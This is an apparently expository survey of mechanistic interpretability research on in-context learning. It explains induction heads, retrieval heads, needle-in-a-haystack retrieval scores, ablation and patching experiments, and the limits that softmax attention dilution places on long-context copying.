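# Mechanisms of long-context and many-shot in-context learning in large language models

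## How a transformer reads its context, and the two-layer induction circuit

In-context learning is a language model's use of its prompt to predict better or to perform a task, with no change to its weights. A model that has processed two pages of a novel predicts the hero's surname more easily on the third. A model given five English words with their French translations, then a sixth English word alone, will usually supply the French. Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from the computation the model runs on the prompt.

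Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks from their weights and internal activations, has one good account of how some in-context learning works, based on a small copying circuit called the induction head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed this circuit in a model with two layers, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Researchers have since described many other mechanisms in larger models and longer prompts, and the obvious question about each is how much of it is the same two-layer circuit. Answering that requires understanding the circuit well, and explaining it requires some vocabulary.

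### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Common words have their own token, while it splits rarer words into several. A leading space can change the split. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is one token with the space but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The model then assigns each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats.

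Inside a transformer, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

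Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different components can write in different directions without interfering with each other. A single position can therefore carry several facts at once, and the induction circuit depends on this. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, then converts the logits into probabilities.

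Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get three short vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then computes how much position $t$ should read from position $s$, and what to add to the stream at $t$:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

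where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax. It turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, and it does so sharply: a score five points above another earns about 148 times the weight. The sums stop at $t$ because a position cannot attend to later ones. Elhage and colleagues make much of the fact that the two halves are separable. Queries and keys settle where a head reads from; values and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what it copies once it reads there.

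The attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text matches the query. Most trained models put the surplus on the first position, which then serves as an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that the first token is a stable place for the surplus because the architecture lets every later position attend to it but lets it attend only to itself.

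Elhage and colleagues had already noticed heads attending to a sink in this way. They also noticed that the value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Plots of attention weights can therefore mislead, because a large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. The model may still depend on the sink, however. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the start token can badly degrade a model trained with one, even though many of the heads that attend to it seem to do little for any particular task.

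To find out whether a model needs a component, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation they replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure what the model loses. In activation patching they run the model on two prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and transplant one activation from the run on $x_2$ into the run on $x_1$. With $M$ as some measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, Barez and colleagues give the share of the difference that the transplant carries as

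$$\frac{M(x_1 \text{ with the patch}) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}$$

A value near 1 means the patched activation accounts for most of the difference in $M$ between the two prompts, and a value near 0 means it accounts for little. The ratio can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, particularly when that difference is small.

### The circuit, step by step

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) follows a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "The Dursleys" occurs several times. The tokenizer splits the name into four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the model has processed one full occurrence and reaches "urs" in the next, the correct next token is "leys", which it can find in the earlier occurrence.

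The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends to the previous position and copies the identity of the token there into a spare part of the stream. After the first layer, the vector at the first "leys" therefore contains the identity of both the current token, "leys", and the one before it, "urs".

The induction head sits in the second layer. Its query at the current position encodes the current token, "urs". Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote at each position, which is the identity of the preceding token, and depend little on the position's own token. The dot product of query and key is therefore large at the first "leys", one position after the earlier "urs", and the softmax concentrates attention there. The value carries the identity of the attended token, "leys", and the output matrix adds it to the residual stream at the current position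 in a direction that raises the logit of "leys".

Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick. Each key encodes the token one place back, so when the query for the current token matches a key, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They call this arrangement, in which one head's output feeds into another head's keys, K-composition. If no key matches, the head attends to the first token and has no effect.

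After a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], the circuit predicts [B]. This rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so the circuit works even on strings that no human wrote. It also makes predictable mistakes. In the same Harry Potter passage, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting that "Potter" once they had induction heads, because they now predicted "D", the start of "Dursley".

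Matching on a single token is also imprecise. The passage often uses the singular "Dursley", where "urs" is presumably followed by "ley", so a head that compares only one token has no reason to prefer "leys". Matching on "The D urs" would resolve the ambiguity. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match approximately over several preceding tokens, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent an induction head that matches on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

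Trained heads in two-layer models follow the clean algorithm to different degrees. In a replication printed with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of real heads with idealized ones and measured how much of the damage from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches recovered another 10%. The textbook description therefore misses about a quarter of the effect of the induction head's attention, even in two-layer models, where the description fits best.

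Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of another circuit that makes the same predictions. In this variant, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their *positions*. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends to them. This circuit doesn't need an earlier head to mark each position with the token before it.

### Why one layer is not enough

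An attention score depends on a query from one position and a key from another. In the first layer, the key at position $s$ depends only on the token at $s$ and its place in the sequence. For induction, the score at $s$ must depend on the token at $s-1$, and an ordinary head can get that information only from an earlier layer.

One-layer models use a cruder form of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copy, but they copy an earlier token to any position where general statistics make it plausible, regardless of which token came before it last time. Each head is also limited in the associations it can represent. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

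Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, the model must output, at every position of a sequence of length $n$, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with constant $h$ and $m$, and with $p$ growing only like $\log n$.

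The proof uses a communication problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, Bob has an index $i$, and Alice must send Bob one message that lets him determine bit $i$. Since she does not know $i$, her message needs at least $k$ bits. To turn this into an induction task, the proof interleaves Alice's bits with symbols from Bob. He puts a question mark just before bit $i$, zeros before all the others, and another question mark at the end, where the correct induction output is bit $i$. In a single layer, Alice's tokens affect each head's output only through a weighted average of their values and one total weight, so she could send Bob those numbers and let him finish the computation. That message takes roughly $hmp$ bits, so if the model solves the task, $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

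The theorem is about growth, so its relevance to actual models is limited. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, well above the context length. The argument about keys better explains why their one-layer models still form no induction heads.

They also tested the argument directly. In a "smeared key" model, each head learns a number $\alpha$ that blends every key with the one before it:

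$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ squashes $\alpha$ to between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the shifted key for free. One-layer models with the change did develop the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual.

### Recognizing an induction head

Working out a circuit from the weights is feasible in a two-layer model but very hard in a large one, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

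The prefix-matching score measures the attention part. The test draws 25 random tokens, repeats the sequence four times and puts a start token in front. The token at position $t$ last appeared at $t-25$, so an induction head should attend to $t-24$, the token that followed it, and to the corresponding positions in any earlier repeats. The score is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to these positions, averaged over ten random sequences. A head that always attends to them scores close to 1. Anthropic's researchers picked out one head in their 13-billion-parameter model as a literal copier. It scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on a separate copying score that runs from −1 to 1.

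The test uses random tokens so that only repetition can guide a head to the right place. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "leys" after "urs" because the two often go together. Because the definition is behavioural, it does not identify the mechanism, and GPT-2's position-shifting heads can pass the test just as well as heads with shifted keys.

### Two things called in-context learning

Determining how much of in-context learning these heads explain requires a way to measure it. The two common ways measure rather different things.

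Token-loss difference is how much better a model predicts a late token in a text than an early one. Olsson and colleagues use the 500th and the 50th:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token over many texts. (They write it with either sign; this way round, larger is better.) They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices give the same picture. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean.

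Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples in the prompt. This measure became well known with GPT-3, whose prompts included sample translations and sums.

A model can achieve a good token-loss difference just by repeating names and phrases, without learning a task. Success on a task may depend on one label token per example, which has almost no effect on an average over ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found that, after the early stage of training, the token-loss difference is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Few people would expect the two-layer model to translate from examples as well as the larger one. Findings about what drives token-loss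 difference therefore may not apply to few-shot accuracy, and some of the disagreement about induction heads comes from conflating the two measures.

### The case that Olsson and colleagues made

The 2022 paper went much further than its predecessor, proposing that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, in the token-loss sense, in transformers of any size. Later work has seriously challenged the strong form of this claim, but the paper shaped nearly all the research that followed.

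The evidence came from 34 transformers that the team followed through training. Some were small, with one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Others had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few had smeared keys. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. The paper puts this jump at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, though it gives 1 to 3 billion in its details on the small models. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period, and the change was big enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models without smeared keys showed none of these changes.

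Later work has studied that jump in small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) finds that, in transformers trained on a synthetic task, the sudden drop in loss coincides with the formation of the induction circuit. At the end of training, removing the first-layer heads' direct route to the output while leaving the circuit intact lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the parameters of a simplified two-layer transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. Three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head, and the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

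Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause. The jump may mark the moment when a model first learns to chain heads across layers, and induction heads may be only the most recognizable of several mechanisms that become possible together. To test cause more directly, they ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. However, they held all attention patterns at their original values while removing a head's output, so a previous-token head, which matters mainly through its effect on the induction head's attention pattern, would appear to have little effect.

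The same ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP may combine the outputs of two heads, or work well enough with only one, so the effects of single ablations no longer add up to the heads' combined effect. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. They ran no ablations on the large models, because the compute required grows faster than model size, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each training run, compared with 200 for the small models.

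Researchers can now run ablations on larger models, at least for tasks that suit the circuit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This is good causal evidence, but the task was to predict repeated token patterns, where one would expect induction heads to matter most.

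The 2022 paper extended its argument from literal copying to in-context learning in general by observing that some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model pass the test on random tokens and also match tokens that are only similar in meaning or kind. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer those heads, but they guessed that the heads perform the same operation and compare more abstract features.

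That guess leaves three possibilities for any mechanism found in a larger model or a longer prompt. It may be the two-layer circuit itself, with the match and the copy thousands of tokens apart. It may be the same match-and-copy operation on richer features, such as the meaning of a word or the class of an example, in which case a feature that earlier layers compute must replace the previous-token mark. Or it may be something else, such as a head that contributes information about the task that cannot be copied from the prompt. A high prefix-matching score alone cannot distinguish these, because a head may copy random strings on the test and do something quite different in ordinary text. Ablation is needed to learn whether a behaviour depends on the head, and patching to learn what information the head carries.

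## Retrieval heads: copying a passage from anywhere in a long text

The induction circuit does not limit how far back the earlier occurrence can be. A head that copies "leys" from the previous page could in principle copy a clause from page 3 of a 200-page contract. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched larger models for heads that copy this way. They found a small number in every model they tested and called them retrieval heads. These heads attend to the same places as induction heads, but it is less clear that they find those places in the same way. Some of the paper's findings also follow from the definition of the score used to identify these heads.

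### The needle test and the retrieval score

The score is based on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence (the needle) somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), then asks the model a question whose answer is only in the needle. The needle is usually a recommendation for how to spend a day in San Francisco, and the question is what the best thing to do there is.

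While the model writes its answer, Wu and colleagues record which earlier position each head attends to most. A head copies a token if that position is inside the needle and holds the very token the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the answer has ten tokens, one per word, "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", and the model reproduces all ten. When it generates "eat", a certain head attends most to the attention sink, so the head gets no credit for that token. When the model generates "sunny", the head attends most to "sandwich", which is in the needle but the wrong word. At the other eight steps, the head attends most to a position that holds the token the model is generating. The head's score on this test is 8/10, or 0.8.

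A head gets credit only if the right token receives more of its attention than any other position. A head that gives 50% of its attention to the sink and 45% to the right token gets no credit, while one that gives the right token 5%, and every other position less, gets full credit.

Wu and colleagues computed the score for open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), and for Mixtral 8x7B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. For each model they wrote three needles with matching questions and checked by hand that the model could not answer without the needle. They inserted each needle at 10 depths in haystacks of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, for a total of 600 tests per model. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1.

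### What the 2024 experiments found

Only 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, and about 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The strongest heads copied at least one needle token in every test. Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with further training on long texts, had 12 of these heads, and Yi-6B-200K had 36. Weaker heads copied only in some contexts, or copied only part of the needle, such as "in Dolores Park".

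Further training mostly kept the same heads. The scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of its long-context, chat and mixture-of-experts descendants. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, as expected, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 5 of layer 16 to do the same job in models from different families.

Later work supports the claim that retrieval heads exist before long-context training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counts them in models with only 0.6 billion parameters. In one configuration, the average number rose from 4 to 7 during long-context training, and all the original heads remained. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B as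 its context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The heads that qualified as retrieval heads at the start scored higher as training went on, and more heads qualified.

To test whether the models need these heads, Wu and colleagues masked, or ablated, them. When they masked the top 50, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on a fresh set of needle tests fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. This result is the best evidence in the paper because the definition of the retrieval score doesn't guarantee it.

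The models made three kinds of error:

- **Incomplete retrieval.** The model reports the sandwich but leaves out Dolores Park. This began when Wu and colleagues masked the heads that score above 0.4, so that only weaker heads remained to copy parts of the needle.
- **Hallucination.** The model writes something fluent that is not in the text, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. The retrieval heads that remain mostly attend to the attention sink.
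- **Wrong extraction.** The model copies an irrelevant passage from the haystack. Here the heads are active but attend to the wrong place. This happened even with no heads masked.

Wu and colleagues also say that the activity of retrieval heads explains whether a model is faithful to its input or hallucinates. Part of this is true by definition, because a head counts as active only when the model is generating a needle token. No head can count as active while the model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge. But the heads attend to the sink during hallucination, which is a real finding because they could have attended to the needle and failed to influence the output.

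On more realistic tasks, they tested only Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 wrote questions about news articles too recent for the model to have memorized. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by as much as 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On benchmarks of general knowledge, multi-step questions and school mathematics, masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model gave only a final answer, presumably because the answer came mainly from knowledge stored in the weights. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, masking these heads greatly reduced its performance, and the model often overlooked important details of the question. Each step of written reasoning has to refer back to the question and the earlier steps, so even a short problem requires copying from context.

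The needle test is now too easy to measure progress. Liang and colleagues found that Hunyuan-A13B reached a steady 100% on the test after 50 billion tokens of long-context training, but the probability it gave to the correct answer tokens kept rising until about 150 billion. The retrieval score can also level off early. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) reports that the number of retrieval heads rises from 10 to 13 or 14 and then stops, while performance on long-context tasks continues to improve.

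### How much of this is induction?

When a model copying the needle has just written "in Dolores", a retrieval head attends to "Park". An induction head would attend to the same position, because "Park" followed the earlier "Dolores". A long haystack might contain a thousand instances of "a", so matching on that token alone is very unlikely to find the right one, but an induction head that matches several preceding tokens can use "eat a" to find "sandwich". Both misses in the worked example are errors expected from an induction head. At "sunny", the head matched only "a" and matched the wrong instance, and at "eat", it had no earlier answer token to match.

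The two-layer circuit in its multi-token form is therefore enough to copy nine of the ten tokens. The retrieval score weights every needle token equally, so a pure induction head could score 0.9 without using the question.

To produce the first token, "eat", the model must use the question to find the needle. The standard test makes even this fairly easy, because the needle repeats the question's words and the answer comes straight after them. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) calls this pattern "forward retrieval" and warns that it may lead testers to overestimate what models can do. If the model begins its answer by restating the question, "San Francisco is" matches the needle word for word, and induction can supply "eat" too.

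Some evidence suggests that models use different mechanisms to start a recalled sequence and to continue it. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on interleaved series of vectors, each marked with a label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume the right series. It needed the label to predict the first vector, but could then rely on the previous vector and the context. The model learned to continue a series well before it learned to start one, and the two abilities used completely separate circuits. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation task. The parallel with needle retrieval is loose, because continuing a series in the toy task requires applying a linear rule rather than just copying.

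Wu and colleagues noted that retrieval heads resemble induction heads, which also search for information and repeat it. In their view, retrieval heads differ because they redirect information according to the context and do not infer a pattern or program from it. Others have treated the two categories as nearly the same. *RazorAttention* (2024) saves memory by discarding stored keys and values that most heads don't need. It selects its "retrieval heads" mainly by their attention to the induction position in repeated text, and adds a few "echo heads", which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token itself.

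The NoLiMa benchmark, described in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), provides a better comparison by removing the words shared by the question and the needle. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. A head that matches tokens has almost nothing to match, so the model must connect the opera house to the city before any head can find the right sentence.

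Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, traced a search of this kind inside models. In their example, the prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The question never mentions Alice, so the model must first work out her name and then search with it. To test this, they took the residual stream at the last token of a story in which Alice was in the office and transplanted it into one in which she was in the garden. If the vector already held the answer, the model should then favour "office". If it held a pointer to a line of the prompt, the model should favour whatever place was on that line. If it held Alice as a search key, the model should favour "garden".

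The vector mainly carried the key. In three hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, moving Alice to a new place made that place the top choice among seven candidates in 67% to 86% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. The figure was only 28% to 39% when her line was at a different position in the list than in the first story, so the vector also carried some information about position. In two of the models, eight heads in one layer did most of the reading, while the third model used more heads. Kale and colleagues chose these heads by activation patching, not by the retrieval score.

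The copying therefore works much as it does in an induction head, but the query can differ. Here it encodes a person whom earlier layers identified, instead of the current token. Matching on this richer feature is needed mainly to begin the copy. Once the model has produced the first token, ordinary induction can copy most of the remaining tokens.

### Heads that find a passage without copying it

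A score that counts copied tokens selects heads that copy. It misses any head that locates the right passage while the model reads the question, or that carries the meaning of a passage into a paraphrase. If such heads exist, Wu and colleagues' list may include the heads that do the final copying but omit those that find the passage.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, made this objection and proposed a different score. They give the model a set of documents $D$ followed by a query $q$. For each head $h$ they add up the attention that flows from the query's tokens to the tokens of the relevant documents $D^*$:

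$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\ \sum_{t_q \in q}\ \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Computing the score doesn't require the model to generate anything or the answer to appear word for word in the text. Zhang and colleagues average the score over a small set of realistic questions and call the highest-scoring heads QRHeads. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 70 questions about long chat histories.

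They then masked the top 32 heads from each method, about 3% of the model's heads, and ran the needle test. Only 8 heads were on both lists. Without the QRHeads, the model failed almost completely. Its performance declined much less without the original retrieval heads, even though those heads had been selected using the needle test.

This is strong evidence against the claim that copying heads are the whole mechanism. One possible explanation is that many heads can copy a token once the model has located the passage, so losing 32 of them matters less than losing the heads that locate it. But Zhang and colleagues do not trace the circuit, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why QRHeads work.

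They also used each set of heads to rank passages by the attention each passage received, and QRHeads did better than the original retrieval heads. They then applied the new score to needle tests to separate its effect from that of the more realistic questions. On Llama, the new score raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 43.4 to 46.8, and the realistic questions added at most another 0.7. In three of their four comparisons, the score accounted for more of the improvement than the questions did. However, ranking by attention favours heads that were selected for their attention, so the masking experiment is better evidence about mechanism.

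Which heads count as retrieval heads depends a good deal on the detection method. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares a copy score with a score that needs only one run of the model. Of all the heads identified by either score, 22% are identified by both in a Qwen model and 47% in OLMo.

Both the retrieval score and QRscore measure where a head attends, not what it adds to the residual stream. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about several images. They ranked heads first by their attention to the relevant image, then by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. The top 100 heads in each ranking had only 35 to 47 in common. Masking these shared heads harmed performance most consistently.

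In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used patching to test the outputs of query-focused heads on text. They masked these heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on eight tasks that required extracting facts from company filings. Restoring the heads' normal outputs recovered much of the answer's lost log-probability, and in some cases nearly all of it, while restoring random or low-ranked heads did not. The outputs of query-focused heads therefore carry information about the answer.

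A model can still fail even when these heads find the right place. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of connections, one step at a time. As the list grew, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps the QRHeads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5%, but their attention to it fell sharply. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) likewise concludes that retrieval heads are necessary but not sufficient for good long-context performance.

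### Does the set change from token to token?

Wu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of tests, which produced one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying criterion to each generated token separately. Its needles contained long random identifiers that the models could not have seen in training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at each step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. Over the whole experiment, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. Lin and colleagues compared sets of heads using the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The index was 0.28 between the heads active at one step and those active at the next, and 0.35 between the active heads and the fixed list of the top 20.

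The set of active heads changes from token to token, but it draws almost entirely on a stable tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a fixed list misses most of what is going on. With 13 active heads and 20 on the list, their index of 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of the 13 are on the list. When they extended the list to 100 heads, the index fell to 0.124, which they took as evidence that the active heads are not just rotating within a larger fixed pool. But the index has to fall when one set becomes much larger than the other, and it would be only 0.13 even if every active head were in the top 100. A value of 0.124 implies that about 95% of them are. A changing selection from a stable pool also fits the earlier observation that weaker retrieval heads copy only certain tokens.

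In the masking experiment, Lin and colleagues ran the model once at each step to find the active heads, disabled them and generated the token again. Accuracy collapsed at nearly every length and depth, and fell much further than when they masked the same number of heads from the fixed list. Other heads partly took over, including several from the top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20. The result shows that the model has limited spare capacity for copying. It is weaker evidence for a special dynamic mechanism, because the procedure disables exactly those heads that have just attended to the correct token. Almost any theory of copying would predict that disabling them does the most harm.

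Lin and colleagues also found that the model's final hidden state correlates closely with which heads copy at that step (canonical correlation 0.97) and two steps later (0.92). They interpret this as a form of planning. A simpler explanation is that copying a long identifier takes many consecutive steps, so a hidden state that reflects being in the middle of a copy will also predict copying at the next step.

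Choosing heads at each step may still have a practical benefit. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Lin and colleagues used five heads to decide which parts of the context the model could see. They scored heads by the share of their attention that went to the supporting facts, since the answer need not be a copy. Choosing the heads afresh at each step gave Llama-3.1-8B an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a fixed five. Three other models improved by less than 0.02. Llama-3.2-3B, which has the fewest heads of the five models, did worse, at 0.50 compared with 0.54. Lin and colleagues suggest that each of its heads may have to serve several functions.

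### Training a model against its masked self

If retrieval heads matter, a model without them should give worse answers in a specific way, and the difference could serve as a training signal. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They find a model's retrieval heads with the needle test and create a masked version of the model by setting those heads' outputs to zero. Both versions answer the same ordinary chat prompts. They then train the normal model with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of its own answers relative to the masked model's.

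The prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the responses 495, yet long-context performance improved. On HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-context task, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.4 to 48.7 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Only part of that gain is due to the retrieval heads. Masking the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers gave 47.2, and using a smaller model to produce them gave 47.5, about half the improvement. The effect specific to retrieval heads is clearer on individual tasks such as ranking passages by relevance, where the score rose from 13.7 to 18.2, while masking other heads lowered it to 11.4. Many-shot in-context learning barely changed, from 83.8 to 84.9.

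Training also affected the intended heads. In Llama, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads.

The other models gained less overall, and Ma and Okazaki attribute this to how widely each model spreads its retrieval. In Llama-3.1, a few heads have high scores and the rest have very low ones, so masking those few makes the answers clearly worse. In Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3 Instruct, retrieval is spread across more heads, which can compensate for the masked ones and leave less contrast to learn from. Qwen3 gained 0.9 points at 128,000 tokens, slightly less than it gained from masking heads at random. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on only three models with comparable score distributions, and the pattern is not perfectly consistent, since at 32,000 tokens OLMo-3 Instruct gained 1.07 points and Llama 1.06.

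## What limits copying over long distances

Every attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the positions it can see. Suppose a retrieval head gives the right position a score $D$ points above $n$ others, which for simplicity all have the same score. The softmax then gives the right position a share of

$$\frac{e^D}{e^D+n}$$

A share of 0.9 requires $D = \ln(9n)$, so every tenfold increase in length demands another 2.3 points of margin.

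| Competing positions | Margin needed for a 90% share | Share if the margin stays at 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, the head still ranks the right position first, but almost all of what it copies is an average of the wrong positions. It would still get a full retrieval score. The same attention budget limits any head that matches and copies, including the heads that label sentences from demonstrations.

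### Is diluted attention the bottleneck?

Real competitors don't all have the same score. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If $m$ competitors score within $\Delta$ points of the right position, the right position's share of attention is at most $1/(1+me^{-\Delta})$. A competitor ten points behind gets about 1/22,000 of the right position's weight, so most of the attention the right position loses goes to near-matches. There are probably few near-matches in a haystack of unrelated essays and many in a large code repository.

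Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in such a repository and asked Qwen3-4B to find it using written reasoning. As the surrounding code grew from 512 to 10,000 tokens, attention to the target fell from 64% to 12%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 10%. With a fixed margin, a single head's attention would fall from 64% to about 8%, so the simple formula gives roughly the right decline. The measured figures are averages over all heads and layers, though, and 64% is surprisingly high given how much attention usually goes to the sink, so the trend is probably more informative than the level.

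Dilution also affects heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, such as previous-token heads. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the same kind of decay for them. As the text gets longer, attention still peaks in the right place, but the peak gets lower. For heads that attend one, two or three tokens back, the predicted form of the decay accounts for 91% to 94% of the variation in the inverse of the measured attention weight.

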